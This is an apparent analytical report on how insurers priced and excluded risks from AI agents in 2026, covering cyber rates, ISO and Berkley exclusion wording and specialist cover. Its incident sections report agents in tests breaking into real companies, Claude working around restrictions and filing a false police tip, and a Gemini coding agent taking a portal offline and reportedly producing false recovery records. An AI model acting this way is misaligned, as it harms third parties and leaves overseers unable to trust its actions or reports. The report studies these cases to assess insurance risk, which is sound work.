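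Hugging Face's side of the incident looks like a conventional cyber loss, because an outsider entered its systems without permission. It should not matter that the outsider was software with no criminal behind it, unless the policy defines an attacker as a person. A company can therefore suffer a loss from someone else's agent without using any AI itself. An insurer that asks applicants only how they use AI would miss this exposure, which nearly every cyber policy has.

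The outcome for the company that ran the agent is harder to predict. Karthik Ramakrishnan, the head of the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that the difficult cases are those with "no conventional attacker". If an ordinary company's agent broke into a supplier's systems, the supplier's insurer might pay first and then try to recover the money from the company. The company's own insurer would have to decide whether a policy written for victims of hacking also covers a customer whose software did the hacking.

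Accumulation is also a concern, because OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol to many customers. But the unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in, and customers' agents run with safeguards that the test left out. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have detected the break-in as unsafe. Underwriters who accept this should treat the incident as strong evidence of what agents can do, but not of how often customers' agents will do it. Otherwise, they have to consider that the same safeguard could fail for every customer at once.

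### Anthropic, Meta and the problem of the denominator

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Two of the organisations had not noticed, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026).

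Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic gave figures that an actuary could use. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs across three incidents, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a company that gives its agents 50,000 tasks a year would have about two such runs a year. That is far too high for ordinary office work, since these were hacking tests. If the rate for ordinary tasks were a thousand times lower, the company would have one about every 470 years, but an insurer with 1,000 such customers would still see about two a year.

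The estimated incident rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, wider search brought the total to four incidents. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. The two rates do not contradict each other, because the first count included only runs where internet access was possible. But an underwriter who used the wrong rate could misjudge the risk by a factor of more than 2,500.

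In early August, Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, after a mistake by its testing partner gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Fortune (2026) names the partner as Irregular, a firm that tests AI systems for developers. The victim could blame both the developer and the contractor, so a claim might fall under the contractor's professional liability policy, which the insurer may never have considered cover for hacking. Before Meta's disclosure, Lowenstein Sandler had concluded that the risk was "no longer hypothetical", although two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern.

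All of these cases came from tests in which researchers had told the models to hack something, as Huo (2026) explains for NPR. The models then attacked real companies instead of the test targets. Very few insurance customers run such tests. The cases provide useful evidence about the risk of insuring an AI developer and the risk of becoming a victim of an attack, but much less about the risk of insuring a retailer that uses an agent to answer emails.

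### Agents outside hacking tests

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added cases from the company's everyday use of Claude as well as from tests. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police marked the tip as spam but called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

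Filling in a form takes no hacking ability, and Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models. An underwriter who worries only about the most capable models would therefore miss this kind of harm. The harm might not lead to a cyber claim either. If a false tip named an innocent person and the police acted on it, that person might sue for defamation.

The clearest example from a user's own deployment involves a coding agent running on Google's Gemini 3.5. A developer reported that the agent, asked to fix a login problem in May 2026, made sweeping changes to the system and took a web portal offline for 33 minutes. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini 3.5*, the agent also reportedly produced false records of the recovery. The developer had been running it with third-party rules that gave it more autonomy, so Google's model was only one possible cause.

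The agent used access that the developer had given it, and no intruder was involved. The outage was also far too short to trigger cover for lost income under many cyber policies. An insurer would probably never hear of an incident like this. But if a similar outage lasted two days, the false records could be a serious problem, because insurers rely on a company's records to work out what happened and how much to pay.

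### Slow detection

OpenAI took eight days to notice its agents' July break-in, and the probing of 13 May became known about four months later. The agents had also caused trouble at RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of this only after an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, discovered it.

According to *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026), the research lab Transluce reported on 28 September that there had been failed attempts to hack the Canadian national archive's website on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce thought the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to them.

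Such delays make each incident more expensive and also distort an insurer's data. Suppose agents cause three incidents a year, spread evenly, and each takes four months to come to light. An insurer that looks back over the past twelve months will know of only two. If incidents are becoming more frequent, it will miss an even larger share, because more of them will have happened in the last four months. Actuaries routinely add an allowance for losses that have happened but have not yet been reported. They usually base it on how long past claims took to be reported, and there is hardly any such history for agents.

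More encouragingly, Hugging Face's staff noticed and stopped the agents within days, without knowing where they came from. A victim's monitoring system can therefore limit the damage if it is good, even when the agent's owner doesn't know anything is wrong. Underwriters can ask about such a system at renewal.

### What insurers said in August

MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies and adapting the language, according to a Reuters article that Claims Journal carried on 28 August. Reuters spoke to eight executives and analysts in the month after OpenAI's disclosure. Ryan Kratz of MSIG USA said insurers would have to keep reviewing their wording as AI became able to find security holes and carry out attacks by itself.

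Most insurers were clarifying how their existing wording applied to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE was extending protection for some AI exposures, and Beazley was developing new cover because its customers wanted AI risks to stay within broad cyber policies. Greg Eskins of Marsh said underwriters recognised that it was important to keep offering a product that responds to these events.

Some executives did mention exclusions. Jenny Soubra of Verisk Underwriting Solutions said one area of discussion was systemic events, in which one AI model contributes to losses at many organisations. Another was agents that work as designed but make an expensive decision, which some insurers might not regard as a cyber event. These are the accumulation and "no conventional attacker" problems, so at least some insurers had drawn the lessons of July. They were considering changes to coverage, which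 a price index would not show.

QBE's Serene Davis called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". On this view, underwriters can estimate how much more often familiar attacks will happen and scale up their expected losses to match. This method works well for criminals who use AI to write better phishing emails, but less well for the break-in at Hugging Face, because no criminal was behind it.

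These statements are weak evidence of what insurers privately believed, because insurers speaking to reporters have an incentive to reassure customers and to avoid admitting that they may have been undercharging them.

### Prices before and after

Marsh's index is a better guide because it records what customers paid when they renewed their policies. Each figure is an average change from a year earlier. The second-quarter cyber figures come from a Taiwanese news report, *AI威脅驟增十倍？* (吳, 2026), and the third-quarter cyber figures come from *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026).

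| Quarter of 2026 | What became public | US cyber | Global cyber | Global property | All commercial insurance, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No major agent incident | Close to flat | Fell | −9% | −5% |
| Second | Mythos (April) | −2% | −4% | −12% | −6% |
| Third | Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta (July and August) | Flat | −4% | −10% | −5% |

Global cyber insurance prices fell every quarter from the third quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. In the third quarter of 2025 they fell by 6%, according to Insurance Journal's *Rates in Review* (2025). A company that paid $100,000 in the third quarter of 2024 and got the average change at each annual renewal would have paid $94,000 in 2025 and about $90,200 in 2026.

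American cyber insurance prices fell slightly faster after the Mythos announcement than before it. They stopped falling after the July incidents, which could be a reaction. Other kinds of insurance are a useful comparison because AI agents had not made property such as warehouses riskier. Between the second and third quarters, the fall in property insurance prices slowed by two percentage points, and the fall in commercial insurance prices as a whole slowed by one. If insurers had raised their estimate of cyber risk, the fall in cyber prices should have slowed more than the fall in other insurance prices, but worldwide, cyber prices fell just as fast as before.

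The comparison is rough because Marsh rounds its figures, its clients tend to be large companies, and averages can hide differences between companies. In Britain, cyber prices fell by 7% on average in the first quarter but by 19% for companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion, according to S&P Global. A Marsh broker there called the market "a bit of a bloodbath". The average claim from large American companies had recently doubled, so insurers were apparently competing hardest for customers whose claims were becoming more expensive.

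Marsh found that in the third quarter underwriters looked more closely at cyber risks linked to AI, outside suppliers, privacy and ransomware. This was a small tightening of conditions, but buyers across the market were still generally getting broader cover, higher limits and lower deductibles.

Outsiders found the fall in prices strange. In September, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reported that the rating agency Moody's had named cyber risk one of the most significant corporate exposures. Moody's warned that attackers could now scan networks for vulnerabilities at machine speed, often faster than defenders could fix them. It also expected fully autonomous, self-adapting malware to take another three to five years. That estimate already looks too long, because the agents in July chose their own target and changed methods as they went.

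In October, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said that AI-related cyber risk had risen tenfold, especially since the release of Mythos, according to The News International's *Jamie Dimon warns Anthropic Mythos sent AI cyber risk up ‘10-fold’* (2026). Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, observed that cyber insurance prices did not yet reflect these warnings.

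### Why prices kept falling

Annual renewal only partly explains why average prices kept falling in the third quarter. Marsh's index covers only customers who are renewing, and insurers could have charged them more straight away, even though a price change takes a year to affect all of an insurer's income. If renewals are spread evenly over the quarter and insurers settle terms a month in advance, a little under half came late enough to reflect OpenAI's disclosure. Charging 10% more for those policies would have raised the average by about 4.5 points, enough to turn the global fall of 4% into a slight rise. The American figure is consistent with an increase of perhaps 4% on late renewals, but the general slowing of price falls explains it about as well.

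Another possibility, which seems unlikely, is that insurers had already priced the risk because they took Mythos seriously in April and so had little left to learn in July. Cyber prices fell throughout the period when insurers would have had to start charging for capable agents. Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, also doubted whether policy terms and prices were adequate for AI risks, which suggests that the market had not already accounted for them.

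Insurers did have room to absorb some increase in claims. In 2025 American cyber insurers paid about 53 cents in claims for each dollar of premium. Suppose, for illustration, that their other costs were 30 cents, leaving a margin of 17 cents, and that AI-related attacks caused 2% of claims. If those attacks became ten times as costly, as Dimon's figure might imply, claims would rise to about 63 cents and insurers would still make money. If the share were 10% instead, claims would rise to about 101 cents and insurers would lose 31 cents on every dollar of premium. They would break even at a share of just under 4%. Prices could therefore stay stable after a tenfold rise, but only if the starting share was small, and insurers do not seem to know what it was. The margin was also left over from price rises after the ransomware wave, rather than set aside for agents.

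Underwriters may instead have decided that the July incidents had little to do with their customers, because the models were taking hacking tests with some safeguards off, unlike customers' agents. This more reasonable argument justifies raising the expected rate only slightly for companies that use agents. But it doesn't justify ignoring the danger to victims, since one victim, Hugging Face, had no part in OpenAI's test.

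The lack of an insured loss fits the evidence better. Cyber insurers kept prices flat after NotPetya, when property policies bore most of the cost, and brokers told S&P Global in November 2025 that no recent loss had been critical enough to push prices up. Insurers did not withdraw from retail or manufacturing after the big attacks of that year either. 吳 also reports that analysts thought prices followed past claims more than possible losses from AI, which would have given insurers little reason to raise prices after the July incidents.

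The lack of a loss explains why prices did not rise, but they kept falling because of capital and competition. Marsh attributed the third quarter's prices to strong financial results, cheap reinsurance, new insurers and extra capacity from managing general agents, which are firms that underwrite on insurers' behalf. Insurance Journal's *Q4 Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4%, in 6th Quarterly Decline* (2026) and *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Extend Decline in Q2 2026* (2026) report much the same forces before any of the incidents. Marsh also mentioned a quiet American hurricane season. Much of the same capital backs storm and cyber cover, so a lack of hurricanes can make cyber insurance cheaper, which is the reverse of how the capital account explains price jumps.

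Competition also makes low prices weak evidence of what any single insurer believes. Suppose one insurer concludes in August that its cyber policies should cost 10% more, while its rivals cut their prices by 4%. Its quote would be about 15% higher than theirs, and many of its customers would leave. It could instead match their price for a year and accept the risk, or match the price and narrow what the policy covers. An insurer worried about one rare catastrophe would do better to narrow the coverage, because an exclusion means it doesn't have to pay for the catastrophe, while a 10% price increase would cover little of the loss.

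### The attacks of October

In the autumn, insurers began to face a large number of attacks, which they had historically reacted to. Marsh's clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). If incidents arrive independently at a steady rate, chance would typically produce a gap less than a quarter as large.

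The comparison has other problems besides chance. Marsh chose which two fortnights to compare, its number of clients may have changed, and companies may report more readily when attacks are in the news. Meredith Schnur of Marsh attributed "a significant number" of the incidents to AI without giving a figure. An incident also may not lead to a claim, let alone an expensive one.

Other firms saw the same trend. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Most reported dramatic increases in breaches in October, and many put the rise at between 30% and 100%. Max Henderson of Kroll says in *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says* (Hinton, 2026) that attacks had increased in every month of the year. Kroll and several of the firms in the Reuters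 survey sell help to victims of cyberattacks, so they benefit from alarm. But some of them were turning away paying customers, which makes exaggeration less likely. The head of the Israeli firm Sygnia said that it rejected as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June.

A shortage of experts could also make each claim larger. Lost income is often the largest part of a cyber claim, and a company that waits a week for someone to restore its systems loses another week of income. Schnur said companies were already taking longer to contain attacks.

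If the number of claims rose as much as Marsh's incident figures and the average claim cost stayed the same, a loss ratio of 53 would rise to about 116. If the surge lasted only three months, the ratio for the year would be about 69, which many insurers could probably absorb. Whether prices rise will therefore depend largely on how long the surge lasts. GlobalData, a research firm, expects global cyber premiums to grow by 6.9% in 2026 and 10% in 2027, but total premiums can grow even if each company pays less, as long as enough new companies buy cover.

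In these attacks, criminals used AI tools on purpose, which is a different risk from the one that surprised people in July. Cyber policies plainly cover such attacks. Marsh published its figures for the last quarter of 2025 in early February 2026, so the first index to include the October surge will probably appear in early 2027. If that index shows that cyber prices rose, the surge alone could explain it, and it will be very hard to tell whether insurers also charged for the risk of agents attacking companies without a criminal directing them.

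## Which losses from AI agents do the new exclusions remove?

Cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording in August 2026, but by then other insurers had spent a year preparing to exclude AI from their policies. Most of the new exclusions apply to liability insurance, especially general liability insurance, which covers injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation. It also pays for a business's lawyers, so losing this cover can be expensive even if the business wins in court.

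### From a standard form to a policy

Most insurers that sell general liability cover build their policies on forms from ISO, which wrote the terrorism exclusion after 11 September and belongs to the data company Verisk. Insurers asked for a way to deal with generative AI, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big “I”, a trade association of independent insurance agents. Verisk responded with optional endorsements dated January 2026.

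An ISO form does not change anyone's cover until an insurer adopts it. The insurer generally has to file the form with the regulator in each state where it wants to use it. Some states have *file-and-use* laws, under which the insurer can treat the form as approved if the regulator does not reject it within a set time. An underwriter then decides whether to attach the form to each customer's policy, usually at renewal. Surplus lines insurers, which take on risks that ordinary licensed insurers turn down, mostly do not need approval for their wording.

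### Verisk's three forms

PropertyCasualty360 prints the text of the three main forms, which is short:

| Form | What it attaches to | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability policy | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability policy | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate products and completed operations cover | Bodily injury and property damage |

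Products and completed operations cover pays for harm from goods a company has sold or work it has finished, such as a deck that collapses a year after the builder leaves. An ordinary general liability policy usually includes this cover, so CG 40 47 removes it there too. CG 35 08 is for companies that buy the cover separately.

All three forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses". The definition is not limited to its listed examples, which are text, images, audio, video and code.

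The insurer has two good arguments that the exclusions apply when an agent moves a crane or buys copper, even though the agent has not obviously created "content or responses". First, the forms exclude harm arising out of generative AI and do not require harmful content. They define generative AI as a kind of system, identified by what it can do. A language model can write text and code, so it fits the definition even while it is operating a crane. Second, agents built on language models act by writing commands as text, which ordinary software carries out.

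The company could reply that an exclusion for *generative* AI should apply only to harm from what the AI generates. The law firm Lathrop GPM seems to read the forms this way for defamation and privacy claims in *The AI Coverage Gap*, which warns that insurers may not pay these claims if they stem from AI-generated content. A court that reads exclusions narrowly might agree with the company, but it would have to add a limit that the forms do not contain.

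The definition fits other kinds of AI less well. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) illustrates insurers' worries with a badly calibrated vision system on a production line. The system approves a whole batch of defective goods before anyone notices, which leads to thousands of identical claims. But if the system only marks each item as a pass or a fail, it is unclear whether those marks count as "responses", so the exclusion may not cover the example meant to justify it.

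Some insurers have removed the doubt about agents by writing their own definitions. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) reports that Insuraviews, a firm that tracks insurers' filings, found that a growing number of definitions name autonomous agents along with language models and image generators.

### How far "arising out of" reaches

Most American courts read "arising out of" broadly, even in an exclusion. IRMI's *Arising Out Of* quotes a federal appeals court that equated the phrase with "originating from", "growing out of" or "flowing from". Courts often apply a *but-for* test, under which a harm arises out of the excluded thing if the harm would not have happened without it.

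Suppose a builder's AI agent chooses roof bolts that are too weak, an engineer approves them without checking, and the roof falls on a visitor. The exclusion probably applies even though the engineer was careless, because the roof would have stayed up if the agent had chosen stronger bolts. It would probably not apply if the agent had only drafted the invoice. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, warns that using AI for a single estimate could trigger the exclusion if the estimate contributes to a later claim.

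An exclusion may also apply when the AI is several steps away from the injury. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a white paper about companies that use AI to investigate workplace accidents. If the AI's findings contribute to a later injury, the insurer may be able to refuse the claim. Haven Safety AI, which co-wrote the white paper, sells a tool for such investigations.

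The forms also do not specify whose AI has to be involved. Tugander and Mann (2025) note in *August 2025 Insurance Update* that an "arising out of" exclusion may apply even if the policyholder did not commit the excluded act. In one of their cases, about a shooting at a rave in Texas, an assault and battery exclusion also removed cover for a negligence claim. By the same reasoning, if another company's agent broke into a factory's network and disabled a safety system, CG 40 47 could remove the factory's cover for the resulting injuries, even if the factory used no AI itself.

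The closest precedent may be an exclusion for losses "arising out of asbestos". A manufacturer of asbestos products wanted its insurer to pay for thousands of settlements. Judge Vanaskie, writing for a federal appeals court, held that the exclusion applied because the losses would not have occurred but for asbestos. But asbestos is easier to identify than AI, and it plainly caused those injuries, whereas an agent's mistake will often be only one of several causes of a loss.

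Companies have some protection when causes are mixed. A liability insurer generally has to defend an entire lawsuit if any part of it might be covered, as lawyers for policyholders point out in Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*. Under New York's test, quoted in New York Appellate Digest, the insurer can refuse to defend only if none of the claims "could exist but for" the excluded activity. If the visitor also sues over a missing handrail, the builder's insurer may have to pay to defend both claims, though not for damages caused by the bolts.

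The outcome may also depend on the state. California courts agree that "arising out of" is broad when it grants cover, but they disagree about how broadly to read it in exclusions (Nesbitt, 2016, *Court split 'arising out of' insurance policy exclusions*). No court seems to have ruled on the new AI forms yet. Alana McMullin of Lathrop GPM said in July 2026 that there was no bellwether case, and in December Lyons still described the disputes as yet to come.

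### Berkley, AIG and Great American

The insurer W.R. Berkley introduced a broader exclusion in 2025. It applies to directors' and officers' insurance, errors and omissions (professional liability) insurance, and fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage benefit plans. It excludes claims arising out of "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", no matter who used the AI. Its listed examples include failure to spot AI content that someone else made, inadequate AI policies, and statements about the company's own AI.

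Berkley's definition also leaves less room for argument about agents. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". An agent that chooses to buy copper has clearly made a decision, but a spam filter or a credit-scoring program makes decisions too. Policyholder Pulse notes that a literal reading would include machine assistance that companies have used for years. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* suggests that only the most sophisticated AI engineers may be able to understand the definition.

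CSIS argues that, because of the word "alleged", a plaintiff need only assert that AI was involved, however weakly, for the insurer to invoke the exclusion. This matters most when the assertion is false. Suppose a client accuses an accountant of relying on an AI tool, and the trial shows that the accountant made the mistake by hand. The insurer could still refuse to pay the damages under Berkley's wording, but would probably have to pay them under ISO's, because the loss did not arise out of AI.

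The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI, as summarised in PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that events leading to claims would "likely increase over time". But it told the newspaper that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions at the time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, AIG wanted the option if claims became larger and more frequent. Great American was among the most active filers in early 2026, along with Liberty Mutual, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and CNA.

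### Four losses

The effect of an exclusion depends on what the policy covered before. The table applies ISO's two general liability forms and Berkley's wording to four losses that an agent might cause:

| The agent | General liability without an AI exclusion | With CG 40 47 | With CG 40 48 | Professional or directors' policy with Berkley's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a defamatory statement | Usually covered | Removed | Removed | Removed |
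| Controls a machine that injures someone | Covered | Removed | Still covered | Removed, but such policies rarely cover injuries |
| Places a ruinous order | Never covered | No change | No change | Removed |
| Exposes data it had permission to use | Sometimes covered as a privacy claim | Removed | Removed | Removed |

Defamation is the easiest case for the insurer. If a travel company's agent replies to a customer's review and falsely accuses a hotel of fraud, the post is content under any reading of the exclusion. Wolf River Electric is already suing Google for defamation over its AI search summaries. *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, in The Decoder, mentions the lawsuit, and CSIS puts the claim at $110 million.

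In the injury case, an agent that runs a warehouse sends a forklift into a visiting driver. (An injured employee would normally claim workers' compensation instead.) If the warehouse's liability policy includes the ISO form CG 40 47, the insurer will argue that the agent runs on a language model and that the accident would not have happened without it. The warehouse may have no other policy that covers the injury, since cyber and professional policies usually exclude bodily injury. The ISO form removes more coverage for this loss than for the other three.

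If a manufacturer's agent orders $5 million of copper instead of $50,000 worth, and the manufacturer loses $1 million reselling the surplus, general liability insurance wouldn't cover the loss even without the new exclusions. Nobody is hurt, nothing is damaged, and the loss is the manufacturer's own rather than a claim by someone else. If the agent was buying for a client and the client sued, professional liability insurance might cover the claim. If the manufacturer's shareholders sued the board, directors' insurance might. Berkley's wording would remove both kinds of cover, so a company that checks only its general liability policy could miss the exclusion that affects these claims.

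**Exposed data.** Suppose an agent with legitimate access to customer records copies them to a public website. General liability insurance has traditionally covered some invasions of privacy, and Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) still lists it among the policies that might cover privacy claims over biometric technology. But many general liability policies already exclude data breaches, so the AI exclusions often remove little further coverage. The company's best chance of coverage is its cyber policy, which the ISO forms do not change. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* still treats a chatbot's leak of personal information as a cyber or privacy incident. However, a cyber policy that requires unauthorised access may not cover an agent that had permission, a problem that predates the AI exclusions.

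### Filed, approved and used

On 23 April 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

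Insuraviews examined filings up to 21 April and found that regulators had approved just over 41% and rejected less than 1%. If most of the other 58% were still pending, regulators had approved nearly all the filings they had decided. When they objected, it was usually because the wording was too broad, lacked a proper definition of generative AI, removed the insurer's duty to defend the customer, or conflicted with new state laws on AI.

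Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* gives a larger number from Trades Coverage, which by 31 July 2026 had found 4,078 filing records in the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota. Of these, 2,369 (58%) were in force. An insurer that files one form in 40 states creates 40 records, so there are fewer insurers than records. Seven insurers made more than 60% of the filings that Insuraviews studied.

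An exclusion is "in force" when the insurer is allowed to use it, so it may be on 10,000 policies or none. The evidence in Rosanes's September article is therefore not enough to support its headline, which puts the exclusion on thousands of policies. AIG, for example, filed exclusions while saying that it did not plan to use them. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies underwriters with evidence about AI risks, also says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers have not necessarily applied the exclusions they have filed.

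Nobody seems to know how many policies carry the exclusions. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, said in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The filing counts also leave out most surplus lines insurers, some of which began using AI exclusions before the ISO forms took effect.

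Insurers may be starting with policies that matter less to small companies. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that Insuraviews studied were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a company's main liability policy has reached its limit. Suppose a company has a $1 million main policy and a $10 million umbrella policy, and only the umbrella policy excludes AI. If the company's agent caused a $900,000 injury, the main policy would cover all of it, but if the injury were $5 million, the company would have to pay $4 million itself.

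### Did the incidents cause the exclusions?

If surprising incidents had led insurers to exclude AI agents, the exclusions should have followed the incidents. These are the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Berkley introduces its exclusion |
| July 2025 | ISO publishes its generative AI forms |
| August 2025 | Insurers begin to file them |
| November 2025 | The Financial Times reports on AIG, Great American and Berkley |
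| January 2026 | The ISO forms take effect |
| February 2026 | Monthly filings peak at 413 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic reveals Mythos; The Information reports the 80% approval rate |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclose their agents' break-ins |
| 31 July 2026 | Trades Coverage counts 2,369 exclusion records in force |

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a year after ISO published the forms and five months after filings peaked in February. Neither that incident nor Mythos can have caused the forms or the peak. The peak may also be weak evidence of fear of AI, because insurers tend to file early in the year to be ready for major renewals, and the ISO forms had only just become usable.

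Lawsuits are a more plausible cause. When the Big “I” described the new forms, it counted at least 11 major American cases over generative AI, including one by the parents of a child who had died by suicide. A study by the broker Gallagher found that AI-related lawsuits grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The total exaggerates how much general liability policies stood to lose, because 23% of the cases were patent and copyright claims, few of which those policies cover.

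Unlike the 2001 terrorism exclusion, which came a month after a catastrophe, the AI exclusions came before any comparable loss. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, still described claims as "very limited" in October 2026. Liability insurers seem to have noticed that they were carrying a risk they had not charged for and acted before it cost them much, which hurricane insurers did not do before Hurricane Andrew.

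The July incidents may still affect how many insurers use the exclusions they had already filed. An underwriter with an approved form can attach it at the next renewal without further approval, so a frightening incident could lead to a sudden loss of cover without any new filings. Policies that renew in January 2027 will be an early test if anyone collects the data.

### The dispute over exclusion

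Insurers say they cannot price the risk. Mosaic, which sells specialist cover for software that uses AI, told the Financial Times that the outputs of large language models were "a black box" and declined to insure them. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers were not modelling, underwriting or pricing AI risks.

Lam argues that exclusions keep other cover available, because an underwriter who can't exclude one risk may refuse to insure the customer at all. Suppose AI might add anything from $100 to $2,000 a year to the expected claims on a $5,000 policy. Without an exclusion, the insurer has to choose a figure and probably adds a margin for the uncertainty. Companies that barely use AI would then pay for a risk they barely have. An exclusion lets them keep their old premium, and companies that use AI more can look for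 specialist cover.

The argument is strongest if companies can buy specialist cover. When ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies, companies could buy separate cyber insurance. Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI cover for contractors among licensed insurers. George Lewin-Smith, whose firm Testudo sells cover for generative AI, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately. AIG's decision to wait is one sign that his estimate was too high, and Testudo had a commercial interest in the prediction.

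Doyle told analysts in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer said that where AI merely changes an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle it" from the other causes of a loss. Marsh has a commercial interest because it makes money by arranging cover, but Studer's point is a good one. If a company uses AI in scheduling, hiring, purchasing and maintenance, an insurer can find a connection to AI in nearly any claim. Policyholder Pulse expects companies to argue that such an exclusion is *illusory*, meaning that it takes away practically everything the policy promised. Courts often refuse to allow this.

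Companies may not know what coverage they have lost. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* asks whether a policyholder or its insurer can tell which of the policyholder's automated systems fit an exclusion's definition. Kenneally says many companies have lost protection they assumed they had, often without notice. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that most brokers' clients have not checked their coverage.

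The people whom agents harm have no say in these insurance and contract terms. Suppose the warehouse in the forklift case has $200,000 of assets and a court awards the driver $900,000. An ordinary $1 million policy would pay the driver in full, but if the policy includes CG 40 47, the driver receives at most $200,000 and the warehouse goes bankrupt. The model's developer is unlikely to cover the warehouse's shortfall, because developers' standard contracts cap their liability.

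The insurers' case is much stronger for accumulation than for ordinary accidents. A forklift injury costs about the same whether an agent or a tired employee caused it, and insurers have decades of data on what injuries cost. But they can't estimate the chance that one flaw will injure people at a thousand warehouses. A sub-limit would reduce that exposure while still paying victims something. If an insurer capped AI losses at $100,000 for each of 1,000 customers, its worst year would cost $100 million instead of $1 billion. The driver could recover $300,000, which is still far too little, but $100,000 more than if the insurer paid nothing. CSIS reports that some insurers already cap AI losses this way in cyber and professional policies.

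Competition may also limit the exclusions. McMullin expects some insurers to hesitate to add them, because a policy without AI cover is less attractive to companies that use AI everywhere, and rivals could offer the cover for an extra premium. With commercial insurance prices falling in 2026, customers could more easily switch insurers. Insuraviews expects the exclusions to split into two kinds, one that excludes all AI losses and one that exempts AI that the customer discloses and lets the insurer audit.

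## How are policies written for AI agents priced, and on what conditions?

A company whose ordinary policies exclude AI can try to buy the missing cover from a specialist. A handful of insurers now sell affirmative cover for AI. Munich Re's *aiSure* describes one such product in the seller's own words, and CSIS surveys the wider market:

| Seller | What makes the policy pay | Who it is for | Highest reported limit | Reported testing |
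|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure, since 2018) | The AI misses an agreed performance target | Companies that sell or use AI | €15 million through the insurer Mosaic | Review of the model's development and past results |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output or a regulatory violation | Companies that use AI | $25 million | None reported |
| AIUC | Liability for harm that an agent causes | Companies that sell agents, such as ElevenLabs | $50 million | Audit, then technical tests every three months |
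| Testudo (since January 2026) | A lawsuit over generative AI | Medium and large companies that use it | None reported | None reported |
| CFC (since June 2026) | Varies, because CFC added AI wording to seven existing products | Buyers of those products | None reported | None reported |

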